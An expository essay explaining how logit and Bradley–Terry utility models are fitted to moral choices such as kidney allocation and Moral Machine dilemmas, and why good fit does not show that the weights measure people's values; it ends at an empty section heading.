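# What good fit of simple utility models to moral choices does and does not reveal

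## How choices are turned into utilities

A utility model is a statistical model of choice that gives each option a number, called its utility, so that people choose options with higher utilities more often. Economists have fitted such models to choices between cars, buses and trains since the 1970s, and marketing researchers use them for choices between products. More recently, researchers have applied them to moral questions. They show people pairs of cases, ask which patient should get a kidney or whom a self-driving car should spare, and look for the utility function that best reproduces the answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) lists such work on organ allocation, autonomous vehicles, food donation and antibiotic use, much of it meant to help build AI systems that decide as the people surveyed would.

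The functions usually contain only a handful of weights, one for each attribute of the cases, such as a patient's age. They often predict new answers well. Whether this good fit also shows that the weights measure what people value depends on how the models work.

### One kidney, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and has no dependents. Patient B would gain 10 years and has one dependent. Keswani and colleagues used both attributes in their kidney questions, but the numbers here are invented.

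The model first reduces each patient to a single number, the systematic utility V, which is a weighted sum of attributes. A weight is the coefficient on one attribute. Let the weight be 0.10 for each year of life gained and 0.50 for each dependent. Then:

V(A) = 0.10 × 20 + 0.50 × 0 = 2.0

V(B) = 0.10 × 10 + 0.50 × 1 = 1.5

The ratio of the weights is an exchange rate between dependents and years of life. One dependent counts as much as five years, because 0.50 / 0.10 = 5, so a patient B with two dependents would have the same utility as A. The sum also involves some less obvious assumptions. The twentieth year counts as much as the first, and a dependent adds 0.50 whether the patient stands to gain two years or thirty. Researchers can loosen these assumptions, for example by giving separate weights to different stretches of the years scale. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL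 Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) treats that version and the plain weighted sum within one framework.

People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer the same question differently on different days. The systematic utility V can't explain this variation alone, because everyone would then pick A every time. The random utility model therefore adds a random term to each patient's V, and the person picks the patient with the higher total. A's V is 0.5 higher than B's, so the person picks B only when B's random term exceeds A's by more than 0.5.

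How often that happens depends on the distribution of the random terms. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians also use for extreme events. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, which has a simple formula, and so the probability of choosing A has one too:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

With a utility difference of 0.5, this comes to 0.62, so A gets the kidney in about 62% of answers. A difference of zero gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Only the difference matters, so adding 3 to both patients' utilities changes no prediction. The unit of utility is also arbitrary, because it depends on a convention about how widely the random terms spread.

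A random utility model with this formula is a logit model. For pairs of options, it is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians often write in terms of positive "strengths". An option's strength is exp(V), and the probability that it is chosen is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. For A against B, that is 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48), or 0.62 again.

### What the random term stands for

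Several people developed versions of the formula, and they disagreed about what was random. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of noisy comparison in 1927 that uses the normal curve where the logit model uses the logistic. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two versions usually give very similar results in practice. They trace the logistic version to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952.

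In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice probabilities. The axiom implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. The textbook chapter *Logit* (Train, 2003) describes how the utility interpretation followed. Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with utility maximization, and Anthony Marley showed that random terms with a Gumbel distribution lead to the formula. The economist Daniel McFadden completed the argument in 1974 by proving the converse, that the formula requires Gumbel-distributed random terms.

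McFadden also changed the meaning of the random term. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) that the psychologists saw individual choice as probabilistic in itself. McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to differences in taste and circumstance that the researcher has not recorded. In the kidney question, the psychological reading is that one person, asked repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers, would pick A about 62 times in 100. On McFadden's reading, 62 people in 100 drawn from the population would always pick A, and the other 38 would always pick B. The equation is the same in both cases, and if each person answers the question only once, the data fit both readings equally well.

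### Estimating the weights

So far the weights have been given. In practice, researchers estimate them from the answers, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable.

If 100 people answer the question about A and B and 62 choose A, the model gives each answer a probability for any candidate utility difference. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A difference of 0.5 gives a log-likelihood of −66.4. A difference of zero gives a lower value, −69.3, and a difference of 1 also fits worse than 0.5 because it predicts too many choices of A. The log-likelihood is highest at a difference of 0.49, where the predicted share choosing A equals the observed 62%.

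However, one question is not enough to determine two weights. The utility difference between A and B is ten times the weight on years minus the weight on dependents, so weights of 0.10 and 0.50 give 0.5, as do weights of 0.20 and 1.50. A second question can distinguish these pairs, such as a choice between a patient who gains 10 years and has no dependents and one who gains 5 years and has one dependent. Weights of 0.10 and 0.50 imply an even split, while 0.20 and 1.50 imply that only 38% choose the first patient. With more questions than weights, the model generally cannot match every observed share, and maximum likelihood selects the weights that make the full set of observed choices most probable.

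*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a worked example with three imagined patients, a, b and c, and 100 answers for each pair. Patient a is chosen over b 63 times and over c 72 times, and b is chosen over c 58 times. The Bradley–Terry model gives each patient a strength. Only relative strengths matter, so the paper fixes a's at 1.00, and the fit puts b at 0.57 and c at 0.40. The predicted shares are 64%, 71% and 59%, each about a point away from the observed one. The predictions are slightly off because two free strengths have to fit three shares. Lowering b's strength would improve the prediction for b against c but worsen the one for a against b.

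When utility is a weighted sum, this procedure is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes that any statistics package can run. It breaks down if every answer favours the patient with more years to gain, because increasing the weight on years then always makes the answers more probable, so no finite weight is best. Li and Xu discuss this problem, known as separation, and the usual remedies, such as a penalty on large weights. They point out that when the answers remain separated, the size of the estimate in the affected direction depends mainly on how strong a penalty the researcher chose.

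### A few weights for thousands of choices

Suppose the years gained can be any whole number from 1 to 30 and the dependents any number from 0 to 4. That makes 150 possible patients and 11,175 possible pairs. A researcher who assumed nothing about how answers to different pairs are related would have to estimate a separate share for each pair. The kidney model uses two weights to give a probability for every pair, including pairs nobody has seen. Such a utility model is called low-dimensional because it uses a few numbers to predict thousands of choices.

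A weighted sum needs fewer numbers than a separate score for each patient because it assumes that an attribute changes the score by the same amount for every patient. Freedman and colleagues fitted both kinds of model. They asked 289 people to compare eight fictional patients who differed in age, drinking habits and one other aspect of health, with two possible values for each. Every participant judged all 28 pairs, which produced 8,092 choices. The researchers first fitted a separate score for each patient, which takes seven free numbers once one score is fixed. They then built the scores from the three attributes, with one weight for each. The reduction from seven numbers to three is modest, but it grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten such attributes would describe 1,024 patients, and the weighted sum would still need only ten weights.

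### The same equation in AI training

Developers of AI systems fit the same equation to human comparisons of AI outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) identifies the standard formula as a binary logit model, estimated by maximum likelihood. The fitted model is called a reward model, and it is used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually start by training a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect pairs of its responses to the same prompt, ask people which response is better, and use these judgments to fit the reward model, which gives each response a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward model is not low-dimensional. It is typically a language model whose word-predicting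 output layer has been replaced by one that produces a number, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million parameters to around 70 billion. But developers convert its scores into choice probabilities with the same formula that turned patient A's lead of 0.5 into a 62% chance of the kidney.

### Three claims that a good fit may be taken to support

Suppose the two-weight kidney model fits a large set of answers closely, whether measured by the share of choices it predicts correctly or by its likelihood. Three conclusions might follow, and each needs different evidence.

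The **predictive claim** is that the model forecasts choices in situations like those it was fitted to. To support it, researchers must test the model on choices that were not used to fit it, from new questions or new people, and say which situations count as similar. McFadden describes an unusually demanding test in Access Magazine. His team surveyed travellers in the San Francisco area and used a logit model to forecast use of BART, a rail system that had not yet opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

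The **process claim** is that the model describes how people reach their choices. In the kidney case, it would mean that people weigh up the years and the dependents, arrive at something like a total for each patient, and compare the totals. Choices alone are only indirect evidence for this. Testing it would require asking questions to which rival accounts of the process predict different answers, or observing the process itself: what people look at, in what order, how long they take and how they explain their decisions. Keswani and colleagues make the same distinction between whether an AI system's judgments match a person's and whether the two reach them in the same way. McFadden also made it about his own successful BART forecast. He wrote that it was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because the model overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how much they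 would use buses once the trains ran.

The **value claim** is that the weights measure what people consider morally important. On this reading, the ratio of 5 means that people think a dependent matters as much as five years of life. Freedman and colleagues use similar language when they describe their scores as one measure of the value that participants collectively place on "saving" each patient. They used the scores to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange and did not recommend them for a real one.

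The value claim requires several conditions that good fit does not establish. The answers have to express moral judgments, not guesses about what the researchers want or a habit of picking the patient at the top of the screen. The weight on dependents has to reflect concern for dependents, not for something people infer from them, such as the patient's age. The ratio between weights should stay about the same when the researchers ask different questions about the same attributes. And if the weights come from a pool of many people, someone has to say whose values they are, since perhaps no individual in the pool would trade one dependent for five years. Rawat states a similar condition for reward models, that learning a reward from preferences does not count as measuring welfare without a reason to interpret the reward that way.

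The value claim does not depend on the process claim. A doctor who has never added up points might still treat one dependent as worth five years across hundreds of cases, and endorse that rate when shown it. Another might add up points exactly as the model does, but only because her hospital imposed a scoring sheet she thinks is unjust.

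## Utility models of moral choices and what their authors concluded

The best-known collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened in June 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car with failed brakes that will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The site asks what the car should do, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

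Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a criminal, a homeless person, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 cover each of six factors twice: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or large, and high or low social status. The site also varies three factors in every dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The nine factors allow about 26 million dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

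### Nine average effects

The main analysis computes an average marginal component effect for each factor instead of fitting a utility model. This effect is the change in a group's chance of being spared when the factor changes, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. The effect of age is 0.49. Respondents spare exactly one of the two groups in each dilemma, so they spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The effect of staying on course over swerving is only 0.06, which means respondents chose to stay on course roughly 53% of the time. The three largest effects favour humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Respondents also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

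Awad and colleagues call these numbers moral preferences and describe the three largest as possible building blocks for machine ethics. This is a guarded value claim. They write that policymakers need not endorse the preferences, and they warn against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want, because visitors chose to take part and most of those who described themselves were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. They make no process claim, noting that a respondent could weigh all nine factors or follow a simple rule such as always letting the car go straight on. They also don't test a predictive claim, since the effects summarize answers that people had already given.

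Some of the evidence bears on the value claim. The effects barely change with the position of a dilemma in the session or the side of the screen on which an outcome appears, so careless clicking cannot explain much of them. Differences between countries also correlate with data from outside the website. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly (a rank correlation of 0.41), and the more a country differs culturally from the United States, the more its answers differed from American ones (0.49). The answers evidently reflect something people brought to the task, but it is harder to say whether this was a considered view about whose life matters more. Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attribute the apparent taste for inequality to the format of the questions.

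### From average effects to personal weights

Average effects describe a group, but Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to estimate weights for individual people. Several of these researchers also worked on the study of average effects.

Their model represents each outcome as a list of 24 numbers, which give the counts of characters saved and details such as how many of them were crossing on a red light. A table of zeros and ones converts the list into 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". Saving a female doctor adds one to "female" and one to "doctor". The utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of these features, and the logit formula turns the utility difference between swerving and staying into a probability of swerving. This is the kidney model from the previous section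 with 18 weights instead of two. Kim and colleagues call the weights a person's "moral principles".

A respondent who completes one session gives only 13 answers, too few to determine 18 weights. The model therefore assumes that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, follow a bell-shaped distribution around a common average. It estimates that average, called the group norm in the paper, along with the spread and the correlations between weights. If people who put a high weight on infants also tend to put a high weight on pregnant women, then someone whose answers favour infants gets a higher estimated weight on pregnant women too, even if she never faced a dilemma involving a pregnant woman. This is a sensible way to use sparse data, but it means that the principles attributed to her are partly a guess based on other people's answers.

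Kim and colleagues tested the model on the first 13 decisions of each of 10,000 respondents. They took samples of 4 to 128 respondents, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler versions. The first had a weight for each type of character, shared by everyone, and the second had shared weights on the abstract features. The third gave each person separate weights, without the group structure. Predictions improved when abstract features replaced characters, and improved further with individual weights and with the group structure. Larger samples did not help the third version, because it estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone.

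This is proper evidence for a predictive claim, because the answers the model predicted were not used to fit it. However, the test situations were close to those used for fitting, with the same people answering on the same website in the same session. Kim and colleagues propose testing the model on other kinds of moral dilemma next.

Kim and colleagues also make an unusually direct claim about process, writing that the model "well-describes how the human mind processes moral dilemmas". Besides its predictions, they examined response times for 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States, leaving out answers that took more than two minutes. They defined the certainty of each decision as how far the predicted probability of swerving was from 50%. Respondents answered faster when this certainty was higher. The researchers conclude that close trade-offs take more mental effort and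 that the model captures this.

Response times are good evidence about how people decide, but this pattern rules out few explanations. Someone who looks for a decisive reason, without adding anything up, will also take longer when no reason stands out. Respondents may also have taken longer on some dilemmas simply because there were more characters to look at. A better test would use a dilemma that is easy for someone computing a weighted sum but hard for someone following a different procedure.

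### Weights that make decisions

If weights measure what people value, a machine could make moral choices using the weights instead of asking people. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons by 1,303,778 people. They fitted a separate utility model to each person. Each model has 23 features: the counts of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Utility is again a weighted sum of the features, plus a normally distributed random term as in Thurstone's model.

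Since a car cannot poll a million models in a split second, the researchers averaged all the weights in advance. If neither technical ways of avoiding the crash nor legal rules settled the matter, the car would choose the option with the highest utility under the average weights. A theorem in the paper supports this method by showing that many common voting rules, including plurality voting and the Borda count (which awards points by rank), would accept that option under the averaged model. The theorem assumes the averaged model, so it doesn't show whether averaging is a fair way to combine the views of people who disagree.

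The headline result compares the averaged model with a vote among the individual models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. These figures show that averaging loses little information compared with a simulated vote. They are no evidence about how often the system agrees with people, because both results are calculated from fitted weights and could match perfectly even if the individual models misrepresented everyone.

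To assess the accuracy of the individual models, Noothigattu and colleagues rely on simulated voters with known weights on ten features. With 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models led to the same collective choice as the true weights in 84.3% of cases, and with 100 comparisons in 92.4%. Because the simulated voters really do use weighted sums, these results show how much data the method needs when its central assumption is true. The real visitors supplied about 14 comparisons each, for 23 weights. Many different sets of 23 weights will usually match 14 answers perfectly, which is the separation problem again. Even unlimited data would not show how much respondents care about numbers as such. The total number of characters is the sum of the 20 counts, so adding 0.1 to the weight on every character type and subtracting 0.1 from the weight on the total leaves every utility unchanged. The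 fitting procedure therefore settles the weight on the total arbitrarily, and that weight can't be interpreted as the value of saving one more life.

The ambiguity about numbers does not affect the system's decisions, because it leaves every utility unchanged. But with only 14 answers to match, two sets of weights may match them all and still lead to different decisions in a new dilemma. Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless describe the learned model as a model of societal preferences, and they argue that the system can make credible decisions in ethical dilemmas. They are putting a value claim to practical use, but they test only the computation that follows if the claim is accepted.

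Freedman and colleagues used their fitted scores only to break ties in a kidney exchange, where an algorithm looks for swaps between patients who each have a willing donor whose kidney does not suit them. They kept the standard rule that the algorithm must arrange as many transplants as possible. Several sets of swaps often reach that maximum, and the algorithm then uses the scores to choose among them. The researchers thought it inappropriate to let a patient's high score outweigh an additional transplant, because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients.

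They also chose which attributes to include more carefully than the Moral Machine studies did. Before collecting any choices, they asked 100 people what a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to take into account. Eighty answers said it ought to consider age, and 10 said it ought not to. The count was 53 to 5 for behaviour that affects health and 44 to 9 for general health. Dependents came a distant fourth. The researchers admit that giving age as an example in the survey probably raised its count. Even so, the survey provides some evidence that people regard the attributes as legitimate moral reasons, which the value claim requires.

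The resulting scores put a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks at 1.00 and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission at 0.24. In the Bradley–Terry model, these scores mean that about 81% of answers favour the healthier patient. Their ratio reflects how reliably participants prefer her, and Freedman and colleagues explicitly reject the reading that people think saving her is four times as important. If everyone agreed that she had a very slightly stronger claim, they would all choose her and the ratio would be enormous.

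The size of the scores hardly mattered. In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62% of pairs whatever the patient's profile. With the scores as a tie-breaker, patients with the best profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the worst. The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results were almost the same. A model used to break ties therefore only has to get the ranking right. This is a much weaker requirement than getting the ratios between scores right, which is a good reason to distinguish between uses before asking whether a set of weights is good enough.

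### In favour of a few weights

These models are appealing partly for practical reasons. Kim and colleagues contrast theirs with deep learning, which often needs millions of labelled examples and produces systems that are hard to interpret. With a model that has 18 weights, researchers can learn something about a person from eight answers, and anyone can inspect the result.

People can also object to specific parts of a simple utility model. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed that cars in unavoidable accidents should not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues could point out at once that this rule conflicts with one of their three strongest effects, and that a government adopting it should be ready to explain why. A regulator who disagreed with the public could find the weight on age, set it to zero and work out which decisions would change.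 This would be very hard with a large neural network. Most of the people Freedman and colleagues surveyed did not regard race as an acceptable reason to give a patient priority. The researchers left race out of the patient descriptions, so the model could not learn to use it directly, though they acknowledge that subtler bias could remain.

Utility models can also predict moral choices well outside the Moral Machine. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, applied the model of Kim and colleagues to a German laboratory study in which 201 people completed a series of virtual reality drives and had to choose which lane, and so which people, to hit. With six features, the model predicted 82% of decisions correctly. It did better than a model with one set of weights for everyone and one that weighted all features equally.

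The same study contains some of the more interesting evidence for a value claim. After driving, participants rated their agreement with general principles, such as that protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others. When Sivill used these ratings as a starting point for each person's weights, accuracy rose to 85.5%, although the result varied considerably with how the data were split. Sivill takes this as support for the theory that people combine a concern for outcomes with moral rules. It seems safer to conclude only that what people say they believe outside a dilemma helps predict what they do in one. Even that would be hard to explain if the weights had nothing to do with people's values.

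But Sivill mainly wanted to warn against reading too much into such models. Accuracy changed with technical assumptions about how far individuals differ from the group average, and Kim and colleagues seem to have chosen those assumptions largely for convenience. Choosing the features was also difficult. Sivill tried the model on 20 more varied dilemmas, about subjects from coma patients to bear attacks, which had no obvious list of features. Accuracy rose as Sivill added features, up to seven, and then fell. Researchers can inspect the weights of a simple model, but only for the features they included.

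### Recent uses of fitted preferences

Researchers now often take such preferences as given and build on them. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, a January 2026 paper, tests language models on 10,000 dilemmas, computes the nine average effects for each model and measures alignment as the distance from the human figures. A model scores best if it reproduces the human preference for high-status characters as closely as the preference for saving more lives. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares language models with the 289 people whom Freedman and colleagues surveyed. The models' choices matched people's on the two most and two least favoured patients, but often depended on a single attribute. DeepSeek's models, for instance, put age first regardless of the patients' other attributes.

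*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) treats the Moral Machine website's country scores as measures of preference strength. The website rescales each effect so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. On sparing the larger group, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68. Japan's zero means only that no other ranked country had a weaker preference, so Japanese respondents may still have preferred to spare the larger group. The audit also applies the scores to robot dilemmas in which nobody dies, so it depends on preferences about fatal car crashes carrying over to quite different situations.

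The value claim goes furthest in papers that use fitted weights in place of the respondents. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a 24-weight Bradley–Terry model to each country's Moral Machine answers and treats the country as a single voter. In one experiment, 10,000 pairs of random outcomes are generated, and each country picks the outcome in each pair with the higher weighted sum, "in line with its moral preferences". This step drops the model's random term, so a country votes as decisively when its citizens split 51 to 49 as when they all agree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps individuals separate. It uses a different dataset to estimate preferences on 15 interpretable dimensions for 2,387 people who had each given at least 20 answers, and these estimates serve as the agents in its analysis. Both papers study how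 to combine preferences, which requires a set of preferences to start from, but their results about real countries or real people are only as sound as the fitted weights.

Other work tries to learn about the decision process. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compares many utility functions over payoffs, using a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. It recommends separate terms for altruism and for comparing oneself with others because it considers these distinct drivers of behaviour. Raising payoffs to a power worsened the score by about 565 points on average across all the models, but improved it by about 225 points once the researchers set aside three types of utility function. These results suggest some caution about inferring motives from the comparisons, since whether a component seems to be part of how people decide can depend on which other components the researcher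 tries with it.

Keswani and colleagues point out that standard methods assume stable preferences, often described by a linear utility function. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses kidney choices from an experiment designed to test that stability. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients a day over 10 days, so one person could give up to 600 answers, compared with 13 in a Moral Machine session. The paper considers decision-makers who follow explicit steps, such as discounting additional years of life before comparing the patients. With hundreds of answers from the same person, researchers can begin to investigate whether she follows such steps or simply adds up the patients' features.

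## What measures of fit measure

Researchers who want to know whether people's choices follow a weighted sum need a way to score the model, and they usually report one of three numbers. Accuracy is the share of choices in which the person picked the option with the higher predicted utility. The log-likelihood, which the first section used to estimate weights, also depends on the probability that the model gave to each observed choice. McFadden's pseudo R-squared compares the model's log-likelihood (LL) with that of a null model, which ignores the attributes and, for instance, gives each patient a 50% chance every time:

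pseudo R² = 1 − LL(model) / LL(null)

A model that predicts no better than the null model scores 0. One that gave every observed choice a probability of 100% would score 1.

These measures can differ on how well a model fits. In the kidney question from the first section, 62 of 100 people chose patient A. A model that gives A a 51% chance of being chosen and one that gives A a 99% chance both have an accuracy of 62%. Their log-likelihoods are −68.9 and −175.6, compared with −66.4 for a model that gives A a 62% chance. Overconfidence does not lower accuracy, so accuracy is a poor check on the size of the weights.

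All three numbers can also be high simply because many scenarios are easy. Suppose that in 70% of a survey's scenarios, 99% of respondents give the same answer, perhaps because the choice is between saving five children and saving a cat. In the other 30%, respondents split 60 to 40. The three models below all give the popular answer a 99% chance in the easy scenarios, matching the respondents, and differ only on the contested ones.

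| Chance given to the majority answer in contested scenarios | Accuracy | Pseudo R² |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 87.3% | 0.65 |
| 50% (a guess) | 84.3% | 0.64 |
| 40% (the wrong way round) | 81.3% | 0.62 |

No model can score above 87.3% without more information about the respondents. A model that guesses on every contested scenario comes within three points of that, and one that gets every contested scenario backwards still scores 81.3%. The contested scenarios therefore hardly affect the score, even though they are the ones for which most people would want a model of moral judgment.

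The mix of questions also limits how well even a perfect model can score. If the survey contained only the contested scenarios, the best possible accuracy would be 60% and the best possible pseudo R-squared 0.03. With only the easy ones, the figures would be 99% and 0.92. Both limits fall further when people change their answers on being asked again.

A model can also fit well simply because it has more weights than there are answers to fit, as the Moral Machine voting system did for each person. Testing the model on held-back answers removes this advantage. But if the held-back questions come from the same survey, they include the same share of easy ones, which inflate the score just as much. The same caution applies to benchmarks that report the accuracy of reward models.

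### What the model could not have fitted

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, object to supporting a theory with free parameters by showing that it fits the data. They argue that a reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether other outcomes were likely in the first place. They add that no theory in the history of psychology seems to have rested mainly on good fits and led to demonstrable progress.

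The Bradley–Terry model does exclude some patterns of choice, as the three imagined transplant patients from the first section illustrate. Most respondents preferred a to b, b to c and a to c, and the model fitted their answers closely. If 72 of 100 respondents had instead chosen c over a, the majority preferences would have formed a circle, which no set of strengths can reproduce. The best fit would then have predicted 49%, 44% and 58% where the observed shares were 63%, 58% and 72%, an error of about 14 percentage points each time.

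The strength of the evidence against the model depends on the number of answers per pair. With 100 answers, chance typically moves a share by about 5 points, so three errors of 14 points would be strong evidence against the model. With ten answers, chance typically moves a share by about 16 points, so the same errors would be little evidence against it.

It also matters whether anyone had reason to expect a circle. If patient a is young and healthy while c is old and ill, hardly any theory of moral judgment implies that people will prefer c, so nearly all the Bradley–Terry model's rivals would pass the test too. A better test would use patients for whom a plausible rival predicts a circle, or at least a share far from the one the Bradley–Terry model implies.

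### Completeness

Economists have since turned parts of this argument into numbers. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, start from the fact that the same accuracy can be impressive or hopeless. Predicting the direction of a stock price correctly 55% of the time from past returns is a striking success. The same score for the movement of the Earth, given the positions and masses of the sun and planets, would be extremely weak. They therefore measure a model against the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information:

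completeness = (error of naive rule − error of model) / (error of naive rule − lowest possible error)

The lowest possible error can be estimated with a lookup table that predicts the average past answer to each question. This works only when every question has many answers. In one data set, 179 students in Zurich gave 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries, each time stating the sure sum they considered as good as the lottery. The mean squared error was 103.81 for a naive rule that predicts the lottery's average payout, and 65.58 for the lookup table. It was 67.38 for cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people misjudge probabilities and value money unevenly. The model's completeness is the share of the lookup table's improvement over the naive rule that it achieves, which is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%. Expected utility theory, which leaves out the misjudged probabilities,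 reached only 11%.

Completeness accounts for the ceiling on predictive accuracy, but easy questions can still raise a model's score. In the invented survey above, a model that guesses on every contested scenario is 92% complete if error is measured by wrong predictions, and 99% complete if it is measured by lost log-likelihood. Its completeness on the contested scenarios alone is zero. Fudenberg and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in data on how people play unfamiliar games. One model was 67% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on games in which a simple line of reasoning clearly favoured one move.

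The measure also depends on what the researchers recorded. A kidney model could be 100% complete given years of life and dependents even if respondents cared a lot about something the survey left out.

### Restrictiveness

A model may be complete because it contains the right structure or because it can imitate almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, separate these explanations by fitting the model to made-up data. They generate random answers that respect a few basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less, and find the version of the model that comes closest to each set. Then they compute:

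restrictiveness = average of (error of closest version of model / error of naive rule)

Restrictiveness ranges from 0, for a model that can fit anything, to 1, for a model that does no better than the naive rule on made-up data. An ideal model has high completeness and high restrictiveness, since it fits what people do but would fit few other patterns of choice.

A three-parameter version of prospect theory had a restrictiveness of only 0.29. On average it removed 71% of the naive rule's error on random data, so its 95% completeness on real data is less remarkable. Counting parameters would not have shown this flexibility. A version with only the two parameters for misjudged probabilities had a completeness of 91% and a restrictiveness of 0.49. Another two-parameter version did worse on both measures, at 84% and 0.43.

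The score depends on which made-up answers the researcher allows, and that choice needs justification. For kidney decisions, the researcher might allow only answers that never favor the patient who gains fewer years when everything else is equal. *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) connects the measure to Rademacher complexity, an older measure of how closely a class of models can match random noise.

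Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, extend restrictiveness to procedures whose inner workings nobody can list, using a ratio of average errors in place of the average ratio. They asked a language model to write a program that predicts lottery valuations, once in a single attempt and once with the chance to run code and revise. The single-attempt procedure was 98.8% complete on real answers, and the one that could run code was 98.9% complete. With 100 simulated lotteries to learn from, their restrictiveness was 0.328 and 0.025, respectively. Both used the same family of economic formulas on the real data, but on simulated data the procedure that could run code usually switched to something more flexible.

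They also tested logit models of consumer demand, which are closely related to the kidney model. Two richer versions, nested and mixed logit, matched simulated market shares better than the plain version but were no more accurate in estimating how demand responds to price. A model can therefore get better at predicting choices without getting better at estimating how much one attribute matters, which is a reason for caution in reading weights as values.

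Even a test on held-back answers evaluates parameters that researchers fitted to very similar answers, as Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*. She instead draws the parameters from values that earlier studies make plausible and predicts the new data without any fitting. Prospect theory kept 66% of its completeness under this rule, and a rival theory, disappointment aversion, kept 3%. The equivalent test for moral choices would use the kidney weights from one survey to predict the answers to another.

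Simple models may do relatively well at predicting choices in new settings. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports a comparison in which flexible algorithms beat economic models of risk on familiar data but did worse in new settings. The economic models did better when the new data involved different lotteries.

### Checking for consistency first

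Made-up data can also help with the more basic question of whether a set of answers is consistent enough for a utility function to describe it. Some utility function explains all of a person's choices exactly when those choices satisfy what economists call the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, the axiom requires that if her choices reveal that she prefers one option to another, directly or through a chain of other choices, no further choice reveals the opposite.

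In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tested the consistency of 39 language models in October 2024. Each model rated its agreement with five moral statements, for example that withholding the truth is acceptable if it spares someone emotional harm. Then, in each of 160 rounds, it picked from up to 100 combinations of ratings, arranged so that moving one rating closer to the model's preferred answer moved another further away. Since the limited menus could force even a consistent chooser into some contradictions, Seror compared each model with 1,000 simulated ones that picked at random from the same menus. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of their random counterparts, and two of these were more consistent than 99%. About two of the 39 would pass the 95% threshold by chance, so there is some order in the answers, but most of the models were hard to tell from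 random choosers. Several simply picked the first option in every round. A utility function can still be fitted to such answers, and Seror did so for comparison, warning that the results have limited validity. Researchers who study people could run the same check before fitting anything, provided that their questions overlap enough for a respondent to contradict herself, but the 13 dilemmas in a Moral Machine session rarely overlap that much.

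### Fifteen million moral decisions

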